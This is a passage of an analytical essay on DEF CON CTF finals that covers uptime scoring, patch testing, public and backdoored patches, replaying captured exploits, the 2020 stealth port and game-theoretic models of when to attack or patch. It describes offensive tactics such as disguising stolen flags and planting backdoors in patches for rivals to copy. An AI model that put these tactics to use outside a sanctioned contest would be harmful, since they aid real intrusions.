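- If nobody is attacking the service yet, the outage saves nothing, and the patch pays only if it later stops more than $2k$ ticks of theft.

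The last case is awkward because it discourages teams from fixing flaws they find themselves before anyone exploits them. A careful team can get around this by testing the patch on its own machines, where a failure loses no points, but it has to guess what the organizers' script will check.

In 2014 each team began with 417 flags on each service. A team that lost 38 flags a tick because a service stayed broken would run out of flags on that service in eleven ticks, or less than an hour.

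Roptimus estimated that 12,377 flags, a quarter of all the flags in the 2013 game, moved between teams only because of failed checks. The group subtracted the flags that had never moved and those that had moved through theft, and assumed that downtime explained the rest. The database did not record downtime losses, which LegitBS promised to fix. When Roptimus replayed the game from the logs, More Smoked Leet Chicken, which had failed the fewest checks, came second with 7,939 points, ahead of the Men in Black Hats, who were second in the published results. Roptimus blamed the downtime figures for most of the mismatch. Another possible cause is that LegitBS, according to its reply, credited some teams after the game for tokens that a network fault had stopped them from submitting.

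The same audit suggests that the scoring program processed failed checks before thefts. If so, a team with only 19 flags left could lose them all for a broken service, and a rival that had stolen from it in that round would get nothing.

Points for downtime need not be a fine. The Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for fully automatic hacking systems which the US defense research agency DARPA held in Las Vegas just before the 2016 finals, used availability as a multiplier. As Fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, reconstructs the formula, a system's score for one service in one round was

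$$100 \times \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

Availability ran from 0 to 1. Security was 2 for a service that withstood every attack and 1 for one that fell to all of them. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 for a system that could break into its rivals' copies. A vulnerable service under attack thus earned 100 a round, a repaired one 200, and one that was down 0. By the calculation above, as under LegitBS's doubled fine, a service needed more than $k$ good rounds to make up for $k$ rounds down. But a service that nobody was attacking earned 200 anyway, so patching it could only lose points.

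Fuzyll calculated that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place out of seven and a $750,000 prize. This estimate is probably too high, since some attacks may have failed only because every real competitor had already patched, and would have worked against an idle system. Even so, several finalists seem to have lost more points by changing their services than they gained by protecting them.

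### Testing patches before they go live

The members of the Order of the Overflow had played under ongoing checks for years and disliked them, because a team could lose points to a test it couldn't see, for a reason nobody would explain. When they took over the contest in 2018, they removed uptime from the score and installed only patches that had passed their functionality tests. Under their first rules, they restored the old version if a patch failed later.

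A team now lost time but no points for submitting a bad patch. The vulnerable copy stayed up, and teams already exploiting it kept stealing flags until the defending team submitted a better patch. Teams no longer had to work out whether a patch was worth the risk of losing points, which removed that reason to hesitate over patching a flaw nobody had used yet.

In the 2021 finals, sixteen teams made a total of 510 attempts to patch over 328 rounds, and the organizers deployed 274 of the patches, or 54 percent, according to the Order of the Overflow's scoreboard, *DEFCON CTF finals 2021 (whole game)* (2021). That averages 32 attempts and 17 working patches per team.

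The refusal rate of nearly half is not a reliable measure of how often top hackers write bad patches. The scoreboard doesn't include reasons for the refusals or a breakdown by team or service, and the same patch submitted ten times counts as ten attempts. Some refusals had nothing to do with the patch, since the Order of the Overflow promised that year to help when a test failed "for some lame reason not relating to the service". The test for deploying a patch checked only that the service still worked, so a deployed patch may not have fixed the vulnerability.

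The totals show that teams submitted patches freely, as one would expect when a refused patch carries no penalty. With sixteen teams, LegitBS's doubled fine would have taken 30 flags from a team for each failed tick. If the 236 refused patches had each gone live for a single tick, the teams would have lost 7,080 flags in total. The actual loss would have been smaller, because teams would have tested their patches more carefully before submitting them.

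Dropping uptime from the score brought the old problem back in another form. A service that is down can't lose its flag, so a team that got a service-breaking patch past the tests would earn the Order's defense point whenever another team's flag for that service was stolen, with no penalty for the downtime. Under the rules in the Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2020 was held Friday, August 7th through Sunday 9th* (2020), the organizers read deployed patches by hand and could disqualify a team, even after the contest, for building a patch to pass the tests and then bring its service down.

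Reading patches by hand is slow and error-prone, as the Order learned that same year. It asked teams to replace a whole cryptographic module in a service called sloootmachine and forbade them to obfuscate the code (scramble it so that others couldn't follow it). The Order reviewed each module after a team installed it. When a rival reported that Tea Deliverers had broken the rule, the Order agreed after a quick look and cut the team off from the game for about six minutes without first asking the team anything.

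The accusation was wrong. Tea Deliverers had packed its module with UPX, a common compression tool whose effect anyone can undo. Later in the game the team asked whether UPX was allowed, and the organizers said yes, not realizing they had punished the team for using it. They found out afterwards and apologized in the Order of the Overflow's postmortem. Losing one tick was a small penalty in a long game, but a rival had caused it with a single complaint. A running check would at least have treated both teams alike.

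### The service that published flags

The 2020 finals also had one service, bdooos, whose patches the Order couldn't test in advance. The Order had designed bdooos for special hardware that each team would hold, but had to rebuild it for ordinary servers when the pandemic closed the office where the hardware was. The patch tests didn't suit the rebuilt version. As a last-minute substitute, the Order ran checks throughout the game on this service alone. When a team failed a check, the service's web page showed that team's flag to everybody.

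The game had no uptime points, so it penalized downtime by publishing the flag of any service that failed its check. Any rival could hand in that flag, so a failed check did about as much damage as a theft by all fifteen opponents. A team could therefore never do better by switching a service off than by leaving it running and letting some opponents steal its flag.

It also makes the value of a risky patch depend on how many thieves there are. Count only the flags that rivals collect, and let $r$ be the number of teams already robbing the service. A patch that fails for $k$ ticks hands out $15k$ flags, while leaving things alone hands out $r(k+m)$. The patch pays when

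$$m > k\left(\frac{15}{r}-1\right)$$

If all fifteen opponents are already exploiting the service, an outage of $k$ ticks loses the team no extra points. If five are, the patch needs more than $2k$ safe ticks to make up for the outage, and if only one is, it needs more than $14k$. A team with a single intruder therefore had good reason to leave the service alone until it was sure of its fix.

Players wondered whether they could now profit by crashing other teams' copies. The Order privately thought this was pointless, because everyone else would get the flag too. It didn't tell the teams so, for fear of giving hints, and later regretted the silence. Its view was also not quite right. A team that crashes a rival's copy gains nothing on the other fourteen teams, but it does gain on that rival, who can't score with its own flag and presumably loses the defense point for that tick. That gain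 could decide a close race, and A\*0\*E beat PPP by only two points that year. However, the Order banned deliberate attacks of this kind.

Published flags stayed on the page until the team's next failure, so they were easy to confuse with the stale flags that a separate fault produced. The Order called the whole arrangement shoehorned.

### Limits on what a patch may change

A patched service can pass every check and still be unfair to attack. Players call the worst cases "superman defenses", general protections that stop any flag theft even if the team understands none of the service's flaws. A team might wrap the program so that it can never open the file holding the flag, or run it inside a virtual machine that hides the flag in memory. The same wrapper would work for every service in the game. Genovese objects that the finals should be about reverse engineering, and that these defenses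 turn them into a contest in administering operating systems.

Legitimate Business Syndicate thought it was possible to design services that resist such defenses, but far easier to deny teams that kind of access to the machine. In 2013 each team had an account on its own machine that could control the services but not the underlying system. In 2015 the organizers restricted system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. By 2017 every service ran inside an emulator for the invented cLEMENCy machine, and teams had no access to an operating system they could harden.

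In 2014 LegitBS projected an animation of the attacks in the contest hall, with a color for each service. It discovered that at least one team had assigned a player to watch the screen as part of a forbidden defensive strategy, and randomized the colors that afternoon.

From 2018, the Order let teams change only certain files in most services, and only a small number of bytes in them. This makes it hard to add a general filter but usually leaves room to repair a single faulty instruction, which shows that the team found the flaw. Teams whose legitimate repair is too long have to find a shorter one or leave the service unpatched.

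### The 2016 platform

For its fourth finals, LegitBS replaced most of its own design with the format of the Cyber Grand Challenge, because the machine that won it was going to play against the human teams. Teams had no server to log in to, so they uploaded replacement programs, firewall rules and attacks to the scoring system, which installed and ran everything.

Each time a team replaced a program, its service was down for one round. In LegitBS's example, a team called Milliways uploads a patched program in round 20. In round 21 its service fails every check by design, whatever the quality of the patch, and every attack on it fails as well. In round 22 the new program is working. A team that sent in five successive improvements therefore lost five rounds of service. If the finals scored rounds as the machine contest did, a patch for a service under constant attack had to keep it safe for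 more than one round after the outage to be worthwhile, which is an easy requirement to meet. Patching a service that nobody was attacking lost the team a round of service and gained it nothing until someone attacked.

LegitBS also graded programs on speed, memory use and space, so bulky protections lowered a program's grade even when they passed the checks.

### Patches that everyone can read

As soon as Milliways' replacement went live, every other team could download it. LegitBS kept this rule in 2017, when it moved to its own architecture, and SRLabs' player reports that it still applied in 2025.

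A public patch helps both defenders and attackers. A defender can install it without having to find the flaw, though copying was never instant in 2016. A team that downloaded Milliways' patched program in round 21 could still lose its flag in that round, and its service was then down in round 22. It was therefore safe two rounds after Milliways' patch first took effect, or one round after if the outage counts as safety. An attacker can compare the patched program with the original to help find the flaw, then use it against every team that hasn't patched.

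It also creates a lot to read. If fifteen teams each replace a service four times, they produce sixty versions of it, and any of them may contain a clue.

Copying the leader's programs doesn't guarantee safety either. Genovese describes a player in 2016 who asked why the team was losing points. When told that rivals were attacking the service, the player protested that the team was running the same programs as the winners. The slides don't explain this, but the leaders may have been losing points on that service too and making up for them elsewhere.

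By 2025 some teams were writing patches for other teams to copy. Such a patch fixes the original flaw but adds a backdoor known to the team that wrote it. It passes the availability check because the check tests what ordinary users do, and they don't use the backdoor. Once other teams install the patch, the team that wrote it uses the backdoor to steal their flags.

How much this hurts the copier depends on the scoring. Under both LegitBS and the Order, a victim lost the same number of points whether one team or ten stole its flag, so a copier gained nothing by reducing its intruders from ten to one. If the victim loses points separately for each theft, as the 2026 rebate suggests, a copier with one intruder is still better off than an unpatched team with ten.

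A team can guard against back doors in a copied patch by reading it before installing it, but this takes some of the time that copying was meant to save. Strict byte limits would make a back door harder to fit in, but the SRLabs player mentions no such limits for 2025. The Friendly Maltese Citizens had no tools for planting back doors that year, and the player lists such tools among the things the team needs to compete with the best.

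## Deciding who sees the attack traffic

A public patch shows rivals where a flaw is, but they still have to work out how to exploit it, whereas a recording of a successful attack gives them the exploit itself. The organizers therefore have to decide whether teams may see the traffic from successful attacks against them, and how soon. They have changed this rule several times since 2018.

### Copying an attack step by step

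Replay works because every team runs the same program, so a request that makes one copy reveal its flag will often work on the others. Copying an attack takes a team roughly five steps.

1. The team collects the recorded packets for its service. A tool such as tulip joins them into conversations, each holding everything that one visitor and the service sent each other.
2. The tool searches the service's replies for flags and marks every conversation in which one went out. If all flags share a format, as in 2018, it can look for that pattern. Otherwise a script can read the team's own flag at the start of each tick and search for that exact string. Tulip's label for such a conversation in 2025 was FLAG_OUT.
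3. A player takes whatever the visitor sent before the flag went out and writes a script that sends the same data to another team's copy.
4. If no flag comes back, the player looks for parts that only made sense in the original attack, such as a user name that is already taken or the address of the machine that collected the flag, and changes them.
5. The team adds the script to the launcher that attacks every opponent in each tick.

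The same recording helps a team defend by showing which part of the program the attacker reached. The team can also replay the attack against its own patched copy to see whether the patch stops it, which the availability check doesn't test.

How much a team gains by replaying another team's exploit depends on how the organizers count points. Under Legitimate Business Syndicate's zero-sum rules, the teams that stole a flag split the points its owner lost, so copying an exploit sharply reduced the inventor's gains without earning the copiers much. Under the Order of the Overflow's formula, every team that stole a flag got a full point for it, however many others submitted the same one. Copying didn't lower the inventor's count, but the copiers' counts began to rise almost as fast. Free access to traffic would have helped copiers more under the Order than under the Syndicate. The Order never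 gave this as a reason for restricting traffic, but it would have been a good one.

### What makes an attack hard to copy

The simplest obstacle to replaying a recorded attack is randomness. A service may open each connection by sending a random number and asking for an answer calculated from it. The recorded answer fits the old number, so a script that repeats it fails. Modern operating systems also load a program's libraries at a different location each time the program starts, and many exploits only work if the attacker knows the current location.

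Many teams replayed the stage one exploit for Jukebooox, the jukebox service from 2025, without understanding it, but they couldn't do this with the other stage. Since the stage one replays worked, that exploit probably contained nothing that depended on a particular run of the program.

In stage two, the flaw let an attacker take control of the program only if the attacker knew where the system's standard library was in memory. To find out, the attacker used the flaw to corrupt the stored address of the simulated laptop's recording, then chose the menu option for downloading the recording. The program sent back a piece of the library's memory instead. From that, the attacker could calculate the library's current location and then send the data that took control.

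A captured copy of that last message held the location from somebody else's run, so resending it would normally be useless. The sound file that made the disk fail didn't depend on the location, so the Maltese Citizens could reuse it unchanged. For the rest, according to SRLabs' player, they had to analyze the other team's exploit until they understood its logic, then write their own. A team that could only replay traffic would have scored on stage one but got stuck on stage two.

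Attackers can also make their traffic hard to read. According to the same player, many teams have special tools for this, but the Maltese Citizens had none. Attackers can make the program they have taken over encode or encrypt the flag before sending it out, so that a search for the flag finds nothing. They can also have the program open a new connection and send the flag through it. The victim's tool then marks a connection that contains the flag but not the attack, and somebody has to work out which earlier connection carried it.

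An attack in several stages causes a similar problem. An attacker might upload a file in one conversation and make the program open it in a later one, so replaying only the conversation that carried the flag out would not work. Tulip handles only TCP, the most common way of carrying a conversation over a network, and the Maltese Citizens would have needed another tool, arkime, for anything else.

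The victim can still copy the attack, since it is somewhere in the recording, but first has to pick it out from the organizers' checks, failed attacks and any decoys rivals have sent. This can take much longer than searching for a string.

### Withholding the recordings

Before 2018, teams normally received the traffic from attacks against them. In their application to run the contest, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues complained that identical programs made stealing exploits "a fairly trivial procedure", and that the game rewarded stealing them almost as much as writing them. They also thought identical programs made opponents interchangeable, because a team could fire the same attack at everybody without thinking about whom to attack.

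They first wanted to fix this by giving each team a different version of a service, without changing who could see the traffic. The versions might have different memory layouts or, for a service or two, even be built for different types of processor. A team could still see an attack that had succeeded against it, but would have to understand the attack before using it on another team.

The drawback was that the organizers would have to write a working exploit for every version to confirm that it was vulnerable, so fifteen teams would mean fifteen exploits for a single service. One version might also be easier to break than the others. The applicants suggested starting with only one or two services. They also suggested not counting flags from a service until a team had stolen them from at least two opponents, so that a team able to break only the weakest version would score nothing.

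The 2018 rules contain no such scheme. Instead, the Order of the Overflow delayed the traffic, releasing a service's recorded traffic only when the service turned orange on the scoreboard. Its stated aim was for teams to spend less time "ripping exploits off the wire". It could enforce the delay because it had taken control of the machines that ran the services, and a team that runs its own server can record the traffic that reaches it.

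The delay continued the next year. Order of the Overflow reported in *dc ctf 2019 finals* (2019) that players had received most of the game's data with a delay during the first two days. In 2020, the group called the delay "massive" and said a service's traffic often arrived when the service was almost ready for retirement.

This protected teams that invented exploits without requiring anything from them in return. A team that was the only one to find a flaw could exploit it for hours while its victims lost flags and had to search the whole program for the cause. The release rule also hurt the teams that most needed the recordings, because they saw an attack only after several stronger teams had used it heavily or after play had settled. By then, much of the value of the service was gone. The Order thought the delay had achieved its purpose of rewarding reverse engineering and original exploits,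 but it regretted that teams no longer had much reason to watch their own networks, which it considered a real hacking skill.

### The stealth port

In 2020 the Order let attackers decide whether the victim could see their traffic. Each attack-defense service had a normal port, whose traffic the victim could read immediately, and a stealth port, whose traffic the victim never got. Both led to the same program. A flag stolen through the stealth port was worth half a point instead of one. The idea came from the choice real intruders face between being quiet and being fast.

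If a team sent any traffic through the stealth port to a victim's service during a tick, that victim's flag was worth only half a point for that tick. This kept teams from breaking in through the stealth port and then collecting the flag through the normal port for the full point. But because the rule applied to each tick separately, an attacker could apparently have installed a backdoor through the stealth port in one tick and used it through the normal port in later ticks, losing only half a point in total if the backdoor survived.

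The penalty for hiding traffic was the same for every team, but it hurt successful attacks more because hidden flags counted in full toward the 600-flag limit. The table shows what those flags are worth to a team that steals a flag from each of its fifteen opponents every tick and so reaches the limit after 40 ticks.

| Attacker hides from | Points per tick | Points at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 600 |
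| The three teams most likely to copy | 13.5 | 540 |
| All fifteen opponents | 7.5 | 300 |

Whether to hide an attack depends on how quickly the victims would react to one they could see. Suppose they would all patch after $c$ ticks. An open attack then earns $15c$ points, and a hidden one earns 300 if nobody finds the flaw independently. Hiding earns more if $c$ is less than 20, or about two hours with six-minute ticks. Without the limit, a hidden attack could make up for its halved points by lasting longer, but the limit means that an attack that can earn 300 points in the open gains nothing from hiding, if only attack points matter.

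Copying changes the sum a little. Suppose a close rival patches its own service, copies the exploit after $c$ ticks, and then robs everybody but the inventor, who has also patched. The rival takes fourteen flags a tick until the service closes. For simplicity, let the inventor keep taking all fifteen, which slightly flatters the open attack. The inventor's lead over the rival on that service is

$$\text{open: } 600 - 14(40-c) = 40 + 14c, \qquad \text{hidden: } 300$$

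Hiding the attack leaves the inventor further ahead if the rival needs 18 ticks or fewer to copy it. A rival that takes three hours (30 ticks) isn't worth hiding from. One that takes 30 minutes (five ticks) would cut the lead to 110 points.

According to the Order of the Overflow, almost all the attacks in the first half of the 2020 game went through the stealth port. This may have been sensible against the best teams, who could probably patch or copy an easy attack in well under two hours. It was probably wasteful against the rest, because hiding an attack from a team that can't read its own traffic halves the value of the flag and protects very little.

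Later in the game, teams became more selective about which attacks they hid. Their choices seemed to the Order to depend on whether the victim was ahead or behind in the score, how well the attacker thought the victim could analyze traffic, and whether the service was about to retire. An exploit for a retiring service needs little protection because it will soon be useless. The organizers were guessing at motives, but they also published the full list of hidden and open attacks, so anyone can compare the choices with the scoreboard.

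Selective hiding relies on the weaker teams being unable to copy the exploit. If an attacker hides from the three strongest teams and attacks the other twelve openly, any of those twelve can copy the exploit and use it through the normal entrance on the strongest teams, who will then see it only a little later.

### Flaws that nobody saw

The stealth port also removed an unintended safeguard, which was that teams could learn of a flaw by seeing an attack that used it. Some flaws are hard to find but easy to exploit. For example, one rarely used command among a program's two hundred might let a visitor download any file. Finding that flaw could take days of reading, but a team that has seen the attack can copy it or remove the flaw in minutes.

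When victims can read their traffic, such a flaw doesn't last long, because its first use reveals it. In 2020 it could stay open as long as the attackers kept using the hidden entrance, and every victim had to find it by reverse engineering. The Order had seen flaws like this produce runaway scores in earlier years. This time the flag limit stopped the attacker by closing the service.

The stealth port carries the same point penalty for every exploit, which suits this problem badly because some exploits are easier to copy than others. An elaborate exploit with several stages is hard to copy even when the victim has a full recording, so its inventor can often use the normal port and take the full point. An exploit that consists of one odd request loses nearly all its value as soon as someone sees it. Teams therefore have the most reason to use the stealth port on the flaws that would be fixed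 fastest if victims could see the traffic.

The Order saw this and suggested that the next step for attack-defense contests might be a balance that allowed some stealth but prevented these attacks, though it didn't propose a way to do so. One obvious option would be to release hidden traffic after a fixed number of ticks, giving attackers a head start but not permanent secrecy. The 2021 rules changed the flag limits but kept the stealth port and still awarded half points for using it.

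In 2021 the Order of the Overflow also passed the recordings through an anonymization filter during the game, and published unfiltered ones afterwards. It didn't explain the filter, which was probably meant to keep teams from seeing who had sent what and using that to tell rivals' connections from the organizers' own. The Order separately gave every team a data file with a nearly complete history of the game, after a short delay. So the victim of a hidden attack could probably learn that it was losing flags, and perhaps to whom, but not how.

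### The finals since 2022

No published rule shows how the Nautilus Institute handled traffic in its four years running the finals. In 2025, teams could clearly read attacks on their services during play, since the Maltese Citizens found both of their Jukebooox exploits that way. The Maltese Citizens player who described this mentions neither a hidden entrance nor a wait for the recordings, but might have left out a short delay.

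If 2025 was typical, Nautilus went back to something like the arrangement before 2018, with public patches as well. Teams had to disguise their own traffic if they wanted secrecy. Doing so doesn't lose a team points, but it takes preparation, which favors large, established teams with tools from earlier years. With the stealth port, a newcomer could hide a good exploit as well as the champions could.

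The Benevolent Bureau of Birds' rebate in 2026 also depended on traffic. A team could win back part of its loss only by finding the stolen flag in its recordings, so the Birds must have given victims at least some recordings. It isn't clear how quickly they provided them. A delay would matter less overnight, when teams had time to study the afternoon's attacks before the game reopened.

The rebate rewards a team for step two of a replay, the search for outgoing flags, even if the team never copies the attack. It also gives attackers another reason to disguise the flags they steal. If the attacker's program encrypts a flag before sending it, the victim may be unable to show where the flag went, and would then lose both the rebate and the chance to learn from the attack. An attacker competing closely with the victim would gain from the lost rebate even if the exploit were too complicated to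 copy.

### Programs that adapt captured exploits

By 2025, tools had automated the first and last steps of a replay, which are finding the stolen flag and launching the finished exploit. On the Maltese Citizens' team, people still did the hard step in between, adapting the attack.

*Your Exploit Is Mine*, a 2017 paper by Tiffany Bao, Ruoyu Wang, Yan Shoshitaishvili and David Brumley, describes an attempt to automate part of the work of reusing captured exploits. It covers exploits that end by making the victim's program run the attacker's own code, called shellcode. Somebody who captures such an exploit usually wants to replace the shellcode, for instance because the original sends the flag to the original attacker. This is difficult because the new code may not fit into the same space, the program may overwrite part of it before it runs, and the changed input may send the program down another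 path that never triggers the flaw.

Their system, ShellSwap, traced how the program processed the original exploit, then rearranged the new code and adjusted the input until the attack worked again. The researchers combined 20 exploits with 5 pieces of replacement code, and ShellSwap produced a working exploit in 88 of the 100 cases. That is a high rate, but the test covered only the swap. In a final, a team would first have to find a complete exploit in its traffic.

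Shoshitaishvili was also one of the three people who applied to run the DEF CON finals at around the same time. Their application lists "attack reflection", or turning an attack back on others, among the fields that the contest advances. So the group that withheld recordings from players for two years included someone who had worked on automating their use. In 2020, the Order complained that replay had too often depended on tools, when it wanted people to analyze their networks.

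Such a program could also start from a patch instead of recorded traffic, working back to the flaw the patch repairs. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible* described this older idea in 2008. *EVIL* (2021), a paper on producing exploits from descriptions in ordinary language, cites both that paper and *Your Exploit Is Mine*. The idea matters in games with public patches, where even an attacker who hides every exploit perfectly has to worry about the first victim who finds and fixes the flaw, because every rival can read the fix.

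Faster copying would also make the stealth port more valuable. In the calculation above, hiding an attack is the better choice if a rival would need fewer than 18 ticks to copy it. If a program could copy it in one tick, an inventor who attacked openly would finish only 54 points ahead of that rival when the service closed, compared with 300 for a hidden attack, even though hidden attacks earn half the points.

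## How a team plays the race between exploit and patch

A team makes most of its choices before it has an exploit worth hiding. Several services are live at once, new ones appear without warning, and nobody knows how long each will last, so the captain first has to decide who works on which service.

### Splitting up

In 2025 the Friendly Maltese Citizens had a Discord channel for each service and kept notes and exploits in CTFNote, a shared notebook written for these contests, according to SRLabs' player. This lets a team cover many services at once, but people sometimes do the same job twice. Hume's *DEF CON 26 CTF Writeups* describes the 2018 finals from inside Samurai, which had won the qualifier. On the first service, a player on the contest floor wrote a script that copied puzzles off his own screen, while others in the hotel suite started on a second way of reading them. Then a teammate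 worked out how the program communicated with its server, which was better than either approach.

Captains also have to weigh work on unbroken services against work on those already under attack. An unbroken service needs the best reverse engineers, who may find nothing. Less experienced players can make progress on a service under attack because they can study clues such as recorded traffic or a rival's patch.

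A team can find a flaw and still be unable to exploit it. In the last two hours of the 2018 finals, Samurai worked out that a service called reeducation measured a visitor's program in the wrong units and let it read eight times too much memory, including the flag. With 40 minutes left, the team couldn't finish an exploit, so Hume wrote a seven-byte patch instead, and a teammate on the floor submitted it 15 minutes before the end. The patch passed the tests, but the organizers had hidden the scoreboard that day, so Hume never learned whether it earned any points. Samurai finished 11th, one point behind RPISEC, so submitting the patch a tick or two earlier could have moved the team up a place.

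### Who got there first in 2021

The scoreboard in the Order of the Overflow's *DEFCON CTF finals 2021* (2021) records 18,570 stolen flags. All sixteen teams both stole and lost flags, and four teams took half of the total. On average, teams stole about 57 flags a tick, as if nearly four teams had each constantly exploited one service on all fifteen opponents.

The first flag theft, from the service ooopf, came between about 12:15 and 12:20 on Friday, a little over an hour after the game's late start. Ooopf had been out for less time than that, although some of the services' files had leaked before the start and may have given teams a few extra minutes. Other services went much longer without a theft. Teams had ooows-broadcooom on Saturday, but nobody stole a flag from it until Sunday.

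Zardus (2021), one of the organizers, kept a running log in *ctf announcements text* of the first team to break each service. Comparing this log with the flag counts and final standings from CTFtime (2021) and the Order's scoreboard shows that being first does little to determine the outcome.

| Team (2021) | Services broken first | Flags stolen | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarBugs | ooopf, ooows-p92021, OGX, hyper-o | 2,707 | 4th (539) |
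| Katzebin | ooows-broadcooom | 2,703 | 1st (869) |
| PPP | none | 2,288 | 2nd (825) |
| Tea Deliverers | barb-metal | 1,573 | 3rd (551) |
| Shellphish | ooows-flag-baby | 599 | 14th (175) |

StarBugs won the most races and stole the most flags, but finished 330 points behind Katzebin. A team could earn at most 350 points from attack that year, so Katzebin must have earned at least 519 of the 650 points available for defense and King of the Hill. StarBugs can't have earned more than about 364 of those points, even if it hid all its attacks, which halved their value, and Katzebin hid none.

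The scoreboard shows only totals, so the speed of the teams that followed has to be inferred. All three attack-defense services that teams broke on Friday had closed by that evening, which gave followers less than eight hours on ooopf. On Saturday StarBugs took 600 flags from ooows-p92021 in a ten-hour day, or at least five per five-minute tick, so on average at least a third of its 15 opponents were still vulnerable. When StarBugs reached the limit on OGX, the organizers called it "quite the close race". A team that steals from every opponent gains 15 flags a tick, so a second team that started five ticks later would be 75 flags behind. Another team therefore probably had an exploit within a few ticks of StarBugs, or had a more dependable one.

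### Fire, hold or patch

A team with a working exploit can use it at once, save it, or patch its own service first. Using it earns flags every tick but may show victims how it works. Saving it keeps it secret, but the team loses its lead if another team finds the flaw first. Patching first protects the team against others who find the flaw, but where patches are public it also points every rival to the flaw. Under the Order, a patch earned nothing until somebody attacked.

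Suppose sixteen teams are playing, a service stays open through tick 60, and team A has an exploit at tick 10. One strong rival, R, copies it $d$ ticks after its first use, repairs its own service at the same moment and starts robbing others. A has repaired its own copy by then. The other fourteen teams never manage either. While A is alone it takes 15 flags a tick, and afterwards A and R take 14 each. If A first fires at tick $s$, it has $n = 61 - s$ ticks to use, and its lead over R on this service is

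$$15 \times \min(d,\ n)$$

| Copying time | A first fires at | A's flags | R's flags | A's lead over R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ticks | tick 10 | 717 | 672 | 45 |
| 3 ticks | tick 40 | 297 | 252 | 45 |
| 30 ticks | tick 10 | 744 | 294 | 450 |
| 30 ticks | tick 40 | 315 | 0 | 315 |

When R is fast, waiting doesn't change A's lead over R, because A gets its three ticks alone either way, but it gives up 420 flags that A would have gained on the other fourteen teams. When R is slow, waiting until tick 40 reduces both A's lead over R and its gain on the other teams, because the service closes before A has used up its time alone.

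Waiting can still help when scores are scaled to the leader, because the same 45 flags count for more when the leader's total is smaller. Suppose A and R each have 1,000 flags from other services, and A leads the field in attack. At the 2021 weights, against a fast R, A is 9.2 points ahead of R if it fires at tick 10 and 12.1 ahead if it holds until tick 40. But waiting also cuts A's lead over a team that has 1,000 flags and never gets the exploit, from 146 points to 80. Holding back is therefore a tactic for two teams competing for the title with everyone else far behind, as in 2020.

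A team has a much better reason to wait when the network is about to close for the night, because the ticks stop but rivals can keep working on a copy of the exploit. Say R needs two and a half hours (30 ticks) to copy the exploit, and A finds the flaw five ticks before the network closes. If A fires at once, it captures 75 flags alone that day, but R can finish its copy overnight and start the morning level with A. If A waits until the morning, it has 30 ticks alone and captures 450 flags. In 2021 the organizers confirmed that teams could get recorded traffic while the game was frozen, so a team that attacked openly late in the day did face this risk.

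The danger is that other teams also work overnight. Samurai learned this in 2018 with bew, a web service released just before the end of the second day that ran any code a visitor entered. Overnight, the team realized that an attacker could modify the running service to leave itself a backdoor and lock everyone else out. If this had worked against every rival when play resumed, it would no longer have mattered how fast teams could copy an exploit.

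To keep its trick secret, Samurai had its script test each target before attacking, because a service patched in a certain way would have published the attack for everyone to read. Hume went to bed at 4 a.m. after a second twenty-hour day and got up just before the game reopened. The script failed with an error in the first minute, and another team had already locked Samurai out of its own service. The organizers then began restarting the servers every couple of minutes to give everyone a chance. Since the trick was no longer secret, Hume removed the precautions, and Samurai then regularly got into a few teams' servers after each restart.

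On the second day, other teams carelessly used exploits against the same service that left stolen flags on a page anyone could read, so Samurai collected them with a script before it had an exploit of its own.

If A does fire, its own patch has to be live before rivals start using copies of the exploit against it. Every tick of delay after that loses A a flag and a defense point. Where patches are public, one that goes live too early gives R a second source to work from, so A would like to have its patch tested and ready, and to submit it as late as it dares. The timing is hard to judge when a failed patch means another wait.

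### The decision as a formal game

*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models the same choice as a formal game. The model is meant to apply to states as well as contests, and the paper cites the US National Security Agency's statement that the agency discloses 91 percent of the unknown flaws it finds. An earlier paper, *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, also modeled players that both attack and defend, but each player chose only once between attacking and disclosing, and the best strategy for whoever found the flaw first was always to attack. The 2017 game runs for many rounds.

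There are two players and one flaw. In each round a player either knows the flaw or doesn't. A player who doesn't know it can only wait. One who does can attack, stockpile (keep the flaw for later) or release a patch, which also makes the flaw public. Five quantities describe a player:

- the chance of finding the flaw in a given round, $p$;
- the chance of catching an opponent's attack and reusing it, $q$, which the paper calls ricochet;
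- the number of rounds it takes to build an exploit from a published patch, $\delta$;
- how fast the player patches its own machines, $h$;
- what the player gains by attacking for one round, $u$.

Whatever one player gains, the other loses. Before a patch is out, a lone attacker gains $u$, and if both attack, each gains its own $u$ minus the other's. Once a patch is out, the gain shrinks as the victim repairs its machines. (The paper defines $h$ as the share already patched but multiplies the attacker's gain by it, which only makes sense if $h$ is the share still open.)

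Neither player can see whether the other knows the flaw, so each keeps a running estimate, $b$. If nobody attacks, the estimate rises only because the opponent might find the flaw alone. An attack adds the chance that the opponent catches it:

$$b_{\text{quiet}} = 1-(1-b)(1-p), \qquad b_{\text{attack}} = 1-(1-b)(1-p)(1-q)$$

If a rival has a 5 percent chance per tick of finding the flaw on its own and, when attacked, a 20 percent chance per tick of catching the attack, it has a 56 percent chance of knowing the flaw after three ticks of attacks. Reaching the same probability without attacks would take sixteen ticks. Over the thirty ticks that A waited in the example above, the rival would have a 79 percent chance of finding the flaw on its own.

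Bao and colleagues then worked backwards from the game's last round to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Once a patch is out, the player who didn't release it should attack as soon as it has an exploit and keep attacking, because its opponent already knows about the vulnerability.

Before that point, the best choice depends on the players' skills. In one example, player 2 gains 20 a round from attacking and player 1 gains 1. Player 2 also catches nine attacks in ten but is much slower to patch. Player 1 does best by publishing the patch and attacking two rounds later, while most of player 2's machines are still unpatched. In another example, both players publish and neither attacks. When Bao and colleagues removed ricochet from that game, both players attacked until the end, and when they made player 2 patch at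 half the speed, player 1 attacked. They also found that players become more aggressive as the game gets shorter, which plausibly applies to the last hour of a final.

### How well the model fits a final

Some of this carries over to a final if player 2 stands for all the opponents together. $h$ is then the share of them that haven't patched yet, so the advice to attack while others are slow makes sense. $h$ seems meaningless for a single opponent, which has one copy of a service and patches it all at once.

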